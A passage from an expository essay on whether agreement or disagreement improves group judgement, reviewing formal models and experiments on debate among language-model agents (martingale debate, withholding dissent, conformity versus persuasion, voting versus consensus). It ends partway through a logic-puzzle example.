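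Agreement harms the group's prediction only when it moves the prediction further from the truth than the original mean. Removing the variance does not by itself make the group less accurate. If all three people adopt the mean, the variance falls from 150 to 0 and the members' average squared error falls from 175 to 25, while the group's squared error stays at 25. If everyone instead defers to the person who predicted 70, the group's squared error rises to 400. If somebody has a good argument for 50 and persuades the others, it falls to zero.

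More disagreement does not necessarily help, either. Predictions of 20, 55 and 90 have a variance of about 817, more than five times the original figure, but their mean is still 55. The individual errors have grown by exactly as much as the variance. Romaniega accuses Page of a basic mathematical error in arguing for diversity. Whether or not that charge is correct, a designer cannot increase the variance and assume that the individual errors stay the same.

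The identity therefore does not show where discussion will move the predictions, which has to be tested empirically. A confident speaker or the first speaker may pull them away from the mean. A designer can check whether discussion helped by recording each agent's first prediction and later comparing both the initial mean and the agreed number with the truth. Separate predictions also show a user the spread, which the average hides. If three agents predict 40, 55 and 70, a council can see that it should prepare for a range of outcomes. It would not see this if the agents had converged on 55.

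### Agreement within small groups

In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that agreement can make an average more accurate. They asked a live crowd of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of the groups' agreed answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the initial estimates. Even the average from just four groups was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial estimates.

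The improvement had to come from groups whose discussion led them to a better answer than the mean of their members' first estimates. If every group of five had agreed on its own mean, the average over all the groups would have equalled the average of all the first estimates.

One likely reason is that participants gave more weight to those who knew more. In *How can we improve democracy* (2017), a contributor to the blog Equality by Lot says he has no idea how many goals were scored in the World Cup and would happily defer to a football enthusiast. A simple average would give his guess the same weight as the enthusiast's. He also objects that the comparison left out groups containing people who answered "don't know". Leaving them out may have made group discussion look better, but it doesn't explain why discussion would improve the remaining groups' answers.

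Consensus can help a group make an estimate if some of the reasons for it are easy to compare. In Navajas and colleagues' study, participants estimating the height of a tower could not look up the answer, but they could recognise a good argument, such as one that started from the height of a familiar building. The result is therefore consistent with Landemore and Page, although estimating a height resembles prediction. The groups also did not have to agree with each other, so their estimates still differed when they were averaged.

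The education writer Stephen Downes quotes the researchers' view that their result supports theories that "authentic deliberation, and not simply voting" can improve democratic decisions. General-knowledge questions are weak evidence for that because they don't involve conflicts of value, but they are closer to what many AI agents do. A designer could copy the arrangement by running several separate debates, letting each reach agreement, and averaging the results. If every debate used the same model, however, they might all share the same error, and averaging would not remove it.

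### What agreement does to the next discussion

The arguments so far have concerned a single decision, but Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer ask what happens when a group has to reopen a question on which it once agreed. If discussion benefits from disagreement and aims at consensus, a successful discussion removes the disagreement that the next one needs. They call this the consensus paradox. Even a reasonable agreement may have to be reopened, because new facts can undermine it and people who had no part in it may come to be bound by it.

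Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer propose three mechanisms. The first is stagnation, in which people stop developing new arguments because nobody opposes them. The second is forgetfulness. Mill worried that people who never have to defend a view lose the reasons they once had for it. The third is conformism, which makes people with doubts reluctant to voice them. As evidence for conformism, they cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers to simple questions after the experimenter's confederates had all given the same wrong answer.

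In the weak version of Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer's hypothesis, a group that reopens the question only repeats its old arguments without improving them. In the strong version, forgetfulness or conformism also makes its reasoning worse than before. The damage might spread to other decisions. They imagine a parliament that bans abortion by consensus because it considers the embryo a human being. When it later debates embryo research, it relies on the same premise, which nobody has examined since.

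Jürg Steiner and colleagues' research on parliaments seems to point the other way, since members gave better reasons on less polarised issues. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer reply that this research covered debates before a decision, while their paradox concerns what happens after one. They add that members can disagree about an issue without being very polarised. The reply is fair, but mild disagreement may still serve a group better than either unanimity or a bitter split.

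When they proposed the paradox, nobody had tested it directly. They suggested assigning people to groups with more or less similar opinions, having each group decide an issue and justify its decision in writing, and then bringing the groups back with new information. A later project set out to test the paradox in parliamentary debates, but its outline, the University of Oslo's *About the project/ Objectives*, reports no findings. In *Deliberation after Consensus*, Friberg-Fernros, Karlsson Schaffer and Holst (2019) traced how views of consensus had changed across generations of deliberative theory, and found that some scholars still defend its original, demanding sense. The paradox remains a plausible hypothesis, but there is better evidence for conformism in general than for the claim that a past consensus makes later reasoning worse.

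For AI agents, much depends on what the program saves between sessions. Suppose five agents recommend closing the street, and the council consults them again a year later.

| What the new session receives | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The agents can produce general arguments afresh, but they lose local facts such as the delivery figures |
| Only "close the street" | The agents lack the earlier reasons, may defer to the answer, and have little to prompt new arguments |
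| The answer and the reasons for it | The losing arguments disappear, and the agents may repeat the winning ones |
| The whole discussion | The agents may still defer to the earlier answer or overlook objections in a long text |

People gradually forget the reasons for their views, whereas a program keeps or deletes its record of them according to its design. Agents that receive only the earlier answer come closest to what Mill called prejudice, because they start from a conclusion whose grounds they have never seen. Agents that receive nothing cannot conform to the earlier agreement, though they may reach it again because the underlying model tends toward the same answer.

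A record may also protect an agent against conformity during a discussion. In *Silent Dissent*, a small model conformed to the majority far more often when it couldn't see its own earlier answer. Because the experiment took place within one debate, it did not test whether records help agents a year later.

### Disagreement that has to end

Agreement can also stop people from collecting the evidence that would correct them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). One of his examples is research on stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, most researchers stopped pursuing a bacterial cause. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren successfully revived the idea about three decades later.

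In Zollman's model, researchers choose between two treatments without knowing which is better. Each round, they try the one they prefer on patients, share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs. A researcher who prefers the worse treatment learns nothing new about the better one. If an unlucky run of results reaches everyone early, they may all abandon the better treatment, and then nobody produces the data that would change their minds.

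A simplified case with two researchers shows why sharing results can be harmful. Suppose a new treatment works for 60% of patients and the old one for 50%. Each researcher gives the new treatment to ten patients and abandons it if fewer than half recover. If they work separately, each has about a 17% chance of abandoning it, and the chance that both do is about 3%. If they pool their twenty patients and decide by the same rule, each researcher's chance of abandoning it falls to about 13%, but they would now abandon it together. Pooling therefore raises the risk that nobody continues testing the better treatment from about 3% to about 13%.

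The group benefits if disagreement lasts long enough for both treatments to get a fair trial and ends once the results are clear. If the researchers were kept apart forever, one of them might go on using the worse treatment while the other gathered overwhelming evidence against it. Zollman found that either sparse communication or strong initial opinions could preserve disagreement long enough. When both were present, disagreement lasted too long and the group did worse.

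Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that sparse communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, mainly when the group is small, each researcher collects little data per round, and the treatments differ only slightly. Otherwise, well-connected groups are about as reliable as sparse ones and reach the answer sooner. With 100 patients each instead of ten in the simplified case, the chance that the pooled results mislead both researchers falls to about 0.2%, so working apart can hardly reduce it further.

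Agents that only reread each other's arguments about the gem problem generate no new data, so Zollman's mechanism does not apply to them directly. It is more relevant to agents that run experiments or test computer code between rounds. If five agents are looking for the cause of a software fault and one early test seems to rule out the database, all five may stop examining it. Having one or two continue would take little effort and would protect the group if the test is unreliable. If the agents can repeat the test hundreds of times before they share results, there is much less reason to keep them apart.

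## Mathematical models of agents that withhold or voice dissent

The researchers in Zollman's model produce new data in every round, but most debating agents only read what the others have written. Their answers can still improve if correct answers spread more easily than incorrect ones. Mathematical models of debate differ in whether they assume this and in what agents can do with their dissent. The models below all score answers as right or wrong, so they apply to the gem problem but not to the street closure.

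### Debate as a fair game

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer equals that answer's share of the total weight. In each round, the agent reads every agent's latest answer, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and these additions update it according to Bayes' rule.

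Suppose five agents each start with an urn holding three balls for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so each answers correctly with probability 0.6. All five answers are then added to every urn as new balls. If all five are correct, the share of correct balls in each urn rises to 0.8, and if only one is, it falls to 0.4. On average three are correct, which gives six correct balls out of ten, so the expected share stays at 0.6.

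Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where playing more rounds does not raise the amount she can expect to take home. Likewise, more rounds of debate do not raise the agents' expected belief in the correct answer. Later rounds also move the belief less, because the same five new balls go into a fuller urn, so the group tends to settle near the belief it reached by chance in the early rounds.

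A majority vote before the debate is more accurate than a single agent. In the example, the majority of the five agents is right with probability 0.683. After one round of debate, that probability falls to 0.667, although each agent is still right with probability 0.6 on average. The five urns now contain the same lucky or unlucky balls, so the agents' errors overlap more and cancel less. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for essentially all of the improvement over a single agent, which fits their experiments, where voting without debate mostly did about as well as debating.

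The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition in every round. The condition can fail if agents differ or if some cannot see others. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where only the middle one reads both others. If only one of the end agents answers correctly at first, the three agents' beliefs in the correct answer can become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25. The middle agent's belief is above the average it sees, about 0.38, so its belief in the correct answer will fall slightly in expectation. An uneven network can therefore break the martingale for individual agents without necessarily moving them toward the correct answer.

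To check the theorem, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five small-model agents over five rounds. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less on four of seven benchmarks. On formal logic, however, it fell in every round, from 49% to 40%, which looks more like a drift toward wrong answers than a martingale. They also ran a more direct test on formal logic, with agents that each saw only some of the others. They repeated the next round five times from the same starting point, and the average result stayed within about 2.3 points of the current accuracy. The martingale is therefore a reasonable first approximation for these models, but not every debate follows it.

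### What tilts the game

The model counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. An agent adds one ball for 595 after reading a clear proof that the chest holds 595 gems, and one ball for 560 after reading a confused argument for 560. If correct arguments are more persuasive than incorrect ones, the game is no longer fair. The theorem doesn't show whether they are, because its update rule assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive.

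Choi and colleagues showed how much a bias toward correct answers could help by preventing agents from changing an answer once it was correct. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% for ordinary debate. Nobody can use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate (2026)* models agents that give more weight to answers stated with more confidence. If confidence correlates with correctness, the agents' expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. It would fall if agents were most confident when they were wrong. *Learning from Self-Debate (2026)* gives each agent a private critique of the discussion and obtains a similar rise if training makes that critique favour the truth.

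A correct answer also has to be present before it can spread. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate (2026)* contrasts the martingale with a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), in which agents infer a hidden concept from the responses they read. In that theorem, one response that strongly fits the true concept makes the next round more accurate than it would otherwise be. *When Debate Helps (2026)* reports debates that depart from the martingale, with larger gains where the initial proposals contained more correct answers that the group could still adopt.

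Pressure toward the majority can also help. Choi and colleagues tested one rule under which an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous majority, and another under which it copies the majority 30% of the time. Both did better on average than ordinary debate. On such benchmarks the majority is right more often than a single agent, so conforming usually moves an agent toward the correct answer, but it does harm when the group starts with a wrong majority.

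### A judge who sees only the agreement

The urn model describes how beliefs change within a debate. Whether the person or program making the decision sees the agents' disagreement can also affect the result. Suppose two agents check 100 true-or-false claims and disagree about 40 of them. The first agent is right about 30 of those and the second about the other 10. A judge who sees which agent said what, and knows their track records, can side with the first agent every time and get 30 right. A judge who sees only what the agents agree on has to guess on the 40 disputed claims and gets about 20 right. The two judges do equally well on the other 60 claims.

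Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, prove a general version of this. Let *X* stand for the agents' initial responses, *M* for everything they write in the debate, and *A*(*M*) for the part on which they agree. If *R* is the error rate of an ideal judge who uses the available material as well as possible, then

*R*(*X*, *A*(*M*)) ≥ *R*(*X*, *M*)

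A judge with the full record can always ignore the disputed parts and decide as a judge who never saw them would, so having the full record cannot increase an ideal judge's errors. Chen and colleagues' judge keeps the agents' initial responses in both cases, so it loses only what the agents added while they were disagreeing. In the example of the 100 claims, the judge loses the initial responses too.

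The full record reduces errors only if the discarded disagreement would sometimes change the verdict. If each agent had been right in 20 of the 40 disputed cases, knowing which agent gave which answer would have been useless without their reasons. Losing information about the answer does not always raise the error rate, although the paper's appendix claims that it does. For example, a discarded message might move the judge's confidence in a verdict from 70% to either 90% or 60% without changing the verdict.

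The ideal judge is also a strong assumption, because extra material can mislead a real judge but not an ideal one. Chen and colleagues found that debaters with assigned sides often invented evidence or made overconfident claims. For that kind of debate, they prove only that an ideal judge learns nothing in the worst case. If the judge expects empty rhetoric and ignores the messages, neither debater gains by being informative, so the judge's expectation proves correct. Opposing sides therefore do not guarantee that useful dissent reaches the judge, although other researchers have found competitive debates that were informative.

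The proposition compares the same messages with and without the disputed parts. This is a good argument for passing on disagreement that has already occurred, but it does not establish what agents would have written under a different instruction. Chen and colleagues then rank collaborative debate at least as high as consensus-seeking debate, but their proof uses the same messages for both. Agents instructed to agree might write better or worse messages than agents instructed to look for missing evidence, and only an experiment can determine which.

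### How withholding can preserve a wrong majority

In the urn model, agents always answer from their beliefs. Mansuri and colleagues separate what an agent believes from what it states, and other agents see only the statements. There are two possible answers, one of them correct. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the latest statements of several others and notes which answer most of them give.
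2. If the majority shares its belief, the agent states that belief.
3. If the majority disagrees, the agent withholds its belief with probability *c* and states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer as its own belief with probability *a*, a step the paper calls internalisation.
4. An agent that has stated its own belief may reconsider it. The chance is ρ times the share of the statements it read that disagree with it. Reconsidering leads to the correct answer with probability *r*.

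Following 100 correct agents in a very large group where almost everyone is wrong shows whether the group can recover from a wrong majority. In this example, *a* = 0.5, ρ = 1 and *r* = 0.8. Every correct agent faces a wrong majority, so it either withholds its belief or speaks against everyone it has read.

| What happens in one round | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct agents at the start | 100 | 100 |
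| Withhold and adopt the wrong answer | −15 | −35 |
| Speak, reconsider and become wrong | −14 | −6 |
| Wrong agents won over by those who speak | +56 | +24 |
| Correct agents at the end | 127 | 83 |

At *c* = 0.3, 70 of the 100 agents speak. If each agent reads four statements, each statement has four readers on average. A wrong agent that reads one correct statement among four reconsiders with probability 1/4, so each correct statement prompts one reconsideration on average. Of these 70 reconsiderations, 56 (80%) lead to the correct answer.

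The general formula comes from the same three flows. In each round, a correct minority loses a share *ca* to internalisation and (1 − *c*)ρ(1 − *r*) to reconsideration, and it gains (1 − *c*)ρ*r* in converts. The last two combine into (1 − *c*)γ, where γ = ρ(2*r* − 1) is the net correction rate, here 0.6. The minority's size is therefore multiplied by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

It grows if (1 − *c*)γ is larger than *ca*. Setting the two equal and solving for *c* gives the critical withholding rate:

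*c*\* = γ/(γ + *a*)

With *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, *c*\* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The correct minority is multiplied each round by 1.27 at *c* = 0.3 and by 0.83 at *c* = 0.7. These factors assume that a statement wins converts immediately, whereas in the model it reaches its readers only in the next round. Including that delay changes the factors to about 1.18 and 0.87 but does not change the threshold.

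Withholding is harmful in this model mainly because agents can internalise the answers they state for the sake of agreement. If they never do (*a* = 0), *c*\* rises to 1, and a correct minority can grow, though slowly, even when most of its members stay silent in any given round. If reconsidering is no better than a coin toss (*r* = 0.5), γ is zero and a small correct minority cannot grow even if everyone speaks openly. In that case its expected size stays the same, as in Choi and colleagues' fair game.

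Above *c*\*, a small correct minority disappears, but a large enough correct group can still prevail. The model therefore has two stable outcomes at high withholding rates, and which one the group reaches depends on the agents' initial accuracy. As long as γ is positive, a group that already agrees on the right answer keeps it, however much its members conform. This matches the success of Choi and colleagues' majority-following rules on questions where the majority is usually right. Conformity is less of a risk for a designer who expects mostly correct initial majorities than for one who uses debate to catch errors that most of the agents share.

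The threshold also requires each agent to read at least three others. If an agent reads only one other, a single correct statement is all it sees, so no opposing majority can outweigh that statement.

### Clues split among agents

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on hidden-profile tasks, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. All members of a group receive shared information that favours a wrong option, while clues that favour the right one are split among them. Only a group that pools its clues can reliably find the answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2006 that dissent helped groups of people on such tasks.

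In the version for AI agents, five agents form a hiring panel and choose between two candidates. The stronger candidate is the one with more positive findings in total. The shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary agent also has two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so it sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. If five such agents pool their findings, the total favours the stronger candidate by 11 to 8. The researchers could also set how many agents started out correct, up to three, by giving those agents enough private findings to identify the stronger candidate alone.

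After answering alone, the agents debated for three rounds. In each round, an agent stated a recommendation and could reveal one private finding, but could not argue for its choice in free text. The researchers then asked for its private answer in a separate query. They ran 120 such tasks with nine language models, two of which did not reason before answering. They measured the gain from discussion as the final majority's accuracy minus the accuracy of the majority before the debate.

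The researchers repeated the tasks under their three instructions (honesty, team cohesion or neither). The honesty instruction told agents that a lone correct dissent was worth more to the team than agreement. The cohesion instruction, which told them to defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong, increased withholding. The gain from discussion fell as the estimated withholding rate rose above the critical rate for the same model and instruction.

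Three further benchmarks tested whether this pattern depended on the hiring task.

| Benchmark | How the clues are split | Gain as withholding rises above the critical rate |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | Each private clue rules out one wrong option | Clearly falls |
| MedEInst | Up to three of five agents hold the one finding that changes a diagnosis | Clearly falls |
| MuSiQue | Each document needed for a multi-step answer goes to one agent | Unclear |

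Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) introduced HiddenBench in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. It has 65 tasks, five of them adapted from experiments with people. According to *Consilience (2026)*, they tested 15 models from four families and found that groups often converged on a wrong answer even though their members together had enough information to find the right one. Larger or better-reasoning models were not reliably better at pooling that information. Mansuri and colleagues nevertheless measured large gains from discussion on HiddenBench and only small gains on the other two benchmarks.

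On MuSiQue, the estimated net correction was negative for every model and instruction, so the critical rate was zero and the two-answer model predicted no recovery from a wrong majority. Discussion still produced a small gain. Mansuri and colleagues point out that agents answer MuSiQue questions in free text, so wrong answers scatter over many phrases and the correct one can lead with fewer votes. Documents an agent has revealed also stay visible to the others. The two-answer model includes neither effect.

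The choice of benchmark affected how much agents withheld about as much as their instructions did. Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where a private clue rules out an option, which gives its holder a clear reason to object. They withheld most on MedEInst, where most private clues are neutral and even the crucial one looks weak beside the shared case description. A designer may get more dissent by giving agents decisive evidence than by telling them to be brave.

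### Reasoning and forced candour

Reasoning models withheld less than the others, but their withholding rates still exceeded their critical rates under all three instructions. Their private answers often moved to the majority along with their statements, which raised *a* and lowered *c*\*. Mansuri and colleagues turned reasoning off, or down to the lowest setting, in six models. Withholding did not change consistently, but internalisation fell or stayed the same, and net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six.

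Selective sharing may explain part of this. Reasoning models tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that does not reason before answering, shared enough evidence more often but made poorer use of it. Overall, it gained more from discussion despite being the weaker model. The comparison measures what a group adds to its members' first answers, so it does not show that reasoning makes individual agents worse.

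These comparisons do not show whether withholding causes the smaller gains. To test that, Mansuri and colleagues recorded their predictions and then set *c* themselves for four models on the hiring task and HiddenBench. In one condition, the program replaced each public answer with the majority's answer, so that *c* was 1, and the gain almost disappeared. This was close to inevitable, because if every agent repeats the majority it sees, a later vote can hardly differ from the first.

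In the opposite condition, the program published each agent's private answer, which forced complete candour and set *c* to 0. This increased the gain from discussion only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so the program had no hidden dissent to reveal. A protocol that only guarantees honesty would probably achieve little for such models, which would need to keep their own judgement for longer or share evidence against it.

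### What the estimated rates measure

The estimated withholding rate can include agents that changed their minds as well as agents that hid their private answers. Mansuri and colleagues counted a round as withholding if an agent stated the majority's answer after giving a different private answer in the previous round, so an agent persuaded by a decisive new finding would also count. In most of the rounds they counted for the reasoning models, the shared evidence favored the majority's answer and the agent's new private answer matched it. Many of these changes could be ordinary persuasion, though by evidence that the group had shared selectively.

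The other rates have similar problems. The model assumes that agents reconsider in proportion to the dissent they see, but when the researchers shuffled the dissent in the transcripts, they found this relationship in only a minority of settings. GPT-4o-mini changed its private answers whether or not it could see any dissent. The researchers therefore treat γ as the observed net movement between wrong and correct answers, which dissent may not have caused.

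The model was better at ranking settings than at predicting how often groups would succeed. The ranking remained accurate when the researchers estimated the rates on half the tasks and measured the gain on the other half. But groups recovered from wrong majorities more often than the model predicted, usually after private clues had reached the shared record. Agents in the model influence each other only through the answers they state, so the model leaves out the pooling of evidence that hidden-profile tasks were designed to test.

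The restriction to two answers is a less serious limitation than the assumption about group size. With more options, wrong agents may split among several answers, which makes it easier for the correct one to lead. But the derivation assumes a group so large that chance averages out, while the teams had four or five agents, all running on the same model. The agents also exchanged short, structured messages, so a lone dissenter could not explain an argument, whereas in the gem problem an agent could show the others its calculation.

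Finally, the "private answer" is only the reply to a separate query, and the estimates depend on how the researchers ask for it. If they request the private and public answers in a single reply, some rounds that would otherwise count as internalisation count as withholding. The measured gain from discussion is similar either way and *c* changes little, but *a*, ρ and *r* shift, and *c*\* depends on all three. To compare protocols by their critical rates, researchers would have to ask for the private answer in the same way each time.

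## Experiments on questions with a known answer

Agents usually agree more after a debate, whether they have learned something or merely given in. When a question has a known answer, experimenters can check how often the agents are right when they agree. They can also measure how much of the change in answers came from the discussion by asking agents to reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer.

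### What unanimity is worth before a discussion

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. All five agents ran on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, and each first answered alone. They were unanimous on 3,852 questions and disagreed on the other 1,048.

By the paper's counts, a single agent was right 75.1% of the time. When all five agreed, their answer was right between 85% and 86% of the time, and when they disagreed, the most common answer was right about 42% of the time. It would therefore help anyone who receives the panel's answer to know whether the agents agreed at the start.

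Still, this unanimity was much weaker evidence than five independent votes would have been. Under the two-answer formula for independent voters, five agents that are each right 75.1% of the time would be right 99.6% of the time when they all agreed. But the agents' errors overlapped heavily, and nearly half of the panel's wrong answers were unanimous before the debate. Hao and colleagues let agents reconsider only the questions that had split the panel, so the debate could not correct those unanimous errors.

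### Three reasons for changing an answer

On 1,040 of the split questions, each agent answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its own first answer. In one condition, it saw only that answer and a request to reconsider. In another, it also saw what the other four had answered, and in the last it saw their reasoning too. This design separates three kinds of change:

- Self-revision: the agent changes its answer although it has learned nothing about the others.
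- Conformity: the agent keeps its answer when it reconsiders alone, but adopts another agent's answer after seeing only what the others chose.
- Persuasion: the agent keeps its answer in both of those conditions, but adopts another agent's answer after reading the reasoning.

Self-revision, in which an agent changed its answer without seeing any other agent's, was more common than conformity or persuasion. It occurred in 37% of the 5,200 cases (five agents answering 1,040 questions each). Of the remaining 3,277 cases, 960 (29.3%) were conformity and 487 were persuasion. Someone who had watched only the debate would have attributed too many of the changes to the group, because agents changed their answers in 2,436 cases after seeing the others', but in 55% of these they had also done so when reconsidering alone.

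| Kind of change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-revision | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Conformity | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Persuasion | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Conformity changed slightly more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, while persuasion did the reverse. But the persuaded agents had already seen the others' answers and kept their own, so many of the easier corrections had probably happened by then. The result therefore doesn't show that reasons work less well than the number of agents who hold an answer.

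The labels also describe what agents did, not why. An agent that learns that three of its four peers chose B has some evidence for B, so switching may be sensible. Each agent reconsidered alone only once, and if its answers vary by chance, it might keep its answer that time and change it another time for reasons unrelated to the group. On a set of graduate-level science questions, three identical requests to GPT-4o produced different answers in 22.4% of paired comparisons. Some of the 29.3% may therefore be self-revision that the single check missed.

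The rates also depend heavily on the model. When reconsidering split questions alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer (47.8%) when it could see what the others had chosen, so seeing their answers seems to have made it less likely to change its own.

### Better agents, the same vote

Individual agents did gain something from the exchange, as the results for GPT-4o show.

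| What each agent saw | Single agents right, split questions | Majority vote right, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (first answers) | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Its own first answer | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| The others' answers as well | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, largely determine its cost. Full debate used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone, but its majority-vote accuracy was exactly the same. Each method got 107 majority answers right that the other got wrong. An extra correct agent doesn't change the outcome when the majority is already right, and agents that change their answers together can turn a correct majority into a wrong one. The result is close to Choi and colleagues' fair game, although these agents did improve individually.

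Hao and colleagues tested whether telling agents to resist conformity would keep them from abandoning correct answers. They trained a statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, using only information available before the exchange, and gave the 20% most likely to do so a prompt encouraging independence. In that group, harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points, with a confidence interval from −3.5 to +2.0, so the experiment detected no benefit.

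The same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points when the researchers used the answer key to select agents that had started with the right answer and were at high risk of abandoning it. Agents can evidently follow an instruction to hold their ground, but a designer who already knew which agents were right would not need the debate.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Debate among smaller models can leave the panel both more united and less accurate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran three-round debates among ten identical agents, which answered independently in the first round. They tested three small models with seven or eight billion parameters. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting.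 For comparison, ten agents revised their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. Both groups decided by taking the most common answer.

In the table below, "agreement" is the average share of agents that gave the most common answer.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, revising alone | Accuracy, debate | Agreement, revising alone | Agreement, debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
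| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 66.7% | 60.7% | 81.7% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 47.7% | 45.0% | 64.0% | 79.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 65.3% | 62.0% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 61.0% | 58.8% | 73.0% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 41.0% | 39.3% | 46.5% | 67.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 48.3% | 20.7% | 55.2% | 42.3% |

The clearest evidence against treating agreement as confidence comes from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where debate raised agreement by 8.4 points and lowered accuracy by 6.0. Llama's changes in agreement and accuracy were small enough to be chance. On the mathematics problems, Ministral agents that had the right number gave it up 70% of the time after reading the other agents' responses. They moved to different answers instead of converging on one, so conformity cannot be the whole explanation.

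Bertalanič and Fortuna call Qwen's individual changes on MMLU-Hard constructive because agents corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and abandoned only 12.9% of right ones. But those percentages apply to groups of different sizes. If 60 of 100 agents start out right, they lose about 7.7 correct answers and gain about 7.6, so debate barely changes the total. Agents that revise alone would do better than that with even a small net gain.

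The researchers also measured how often one or more of the ten agents had the correct answer but the group voted for a wrong one. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one agent had the right number in 53.0% of problems, while the group chose it in 20.7%. Agents are unlikely to guess a large number correctly, so the vote was discarding knowledge. The equivalent gap on MMLU-Hard, 13.7 to 24.3 points depending on the model, is weaker evidence of this because ten agents guessing at random among four options would include the right one 94% of the time.

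Two features of the design may have put debate at a disadvantage. Each agent saw only about 140 tokens of another's reasoning, perhaps a hundred words, which may have cut off the step it needed to check. The program also listed the most confident agents first, although small models' stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness. But Qwen scored higher on GSM-Hard when it read reasoning about unrelated problems (63.2%) than when it read its peers' work on the same problem, which suggests that its peers' reasoning was not much use. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone.

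Mixing models does not reliably solve the problem. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten different teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It compared each team's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate, with 100 questions per benchmark and five runs of each experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, all ten teams did worse after debating. Some of the losses were within the margin of error, but the accuracy of a team of two Llamas and one Mistral fell from 58.2% to 50.2%. Seven teams also did worse on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, while six improved on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

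The team with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K but lost 1.2 on CommonsenseQA. Agents gave up correct answers most often when no other agent shared them. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling agents that they would score one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The instruction did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers that agents gave up, and in many cases the number went up.

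The rule for choosing the final answer also affects performance. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg et al., 2025) compared seven decision rules while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Relative to the other rules, voting rules improved performance by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, and consensus rules improved it by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. More rounds of discussion before a vote lowered performance.

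This does not necessarily contradict Landemore and Page's view that consensus suits problem solving, because they meant agreement that results from good discussion, not a rule that requires agreement. Under a vote, an agent can keep a solution that the others have failed to understand.

### When a correct solution spreads

The best experimental case for convergence comes from puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and a spy, who may do either. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of those two is telling the truth. Working out the roles takes some effort, but once someone proposes that Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave and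 the fourth player, Peter, is the spy, anyone can check that the statements fit.

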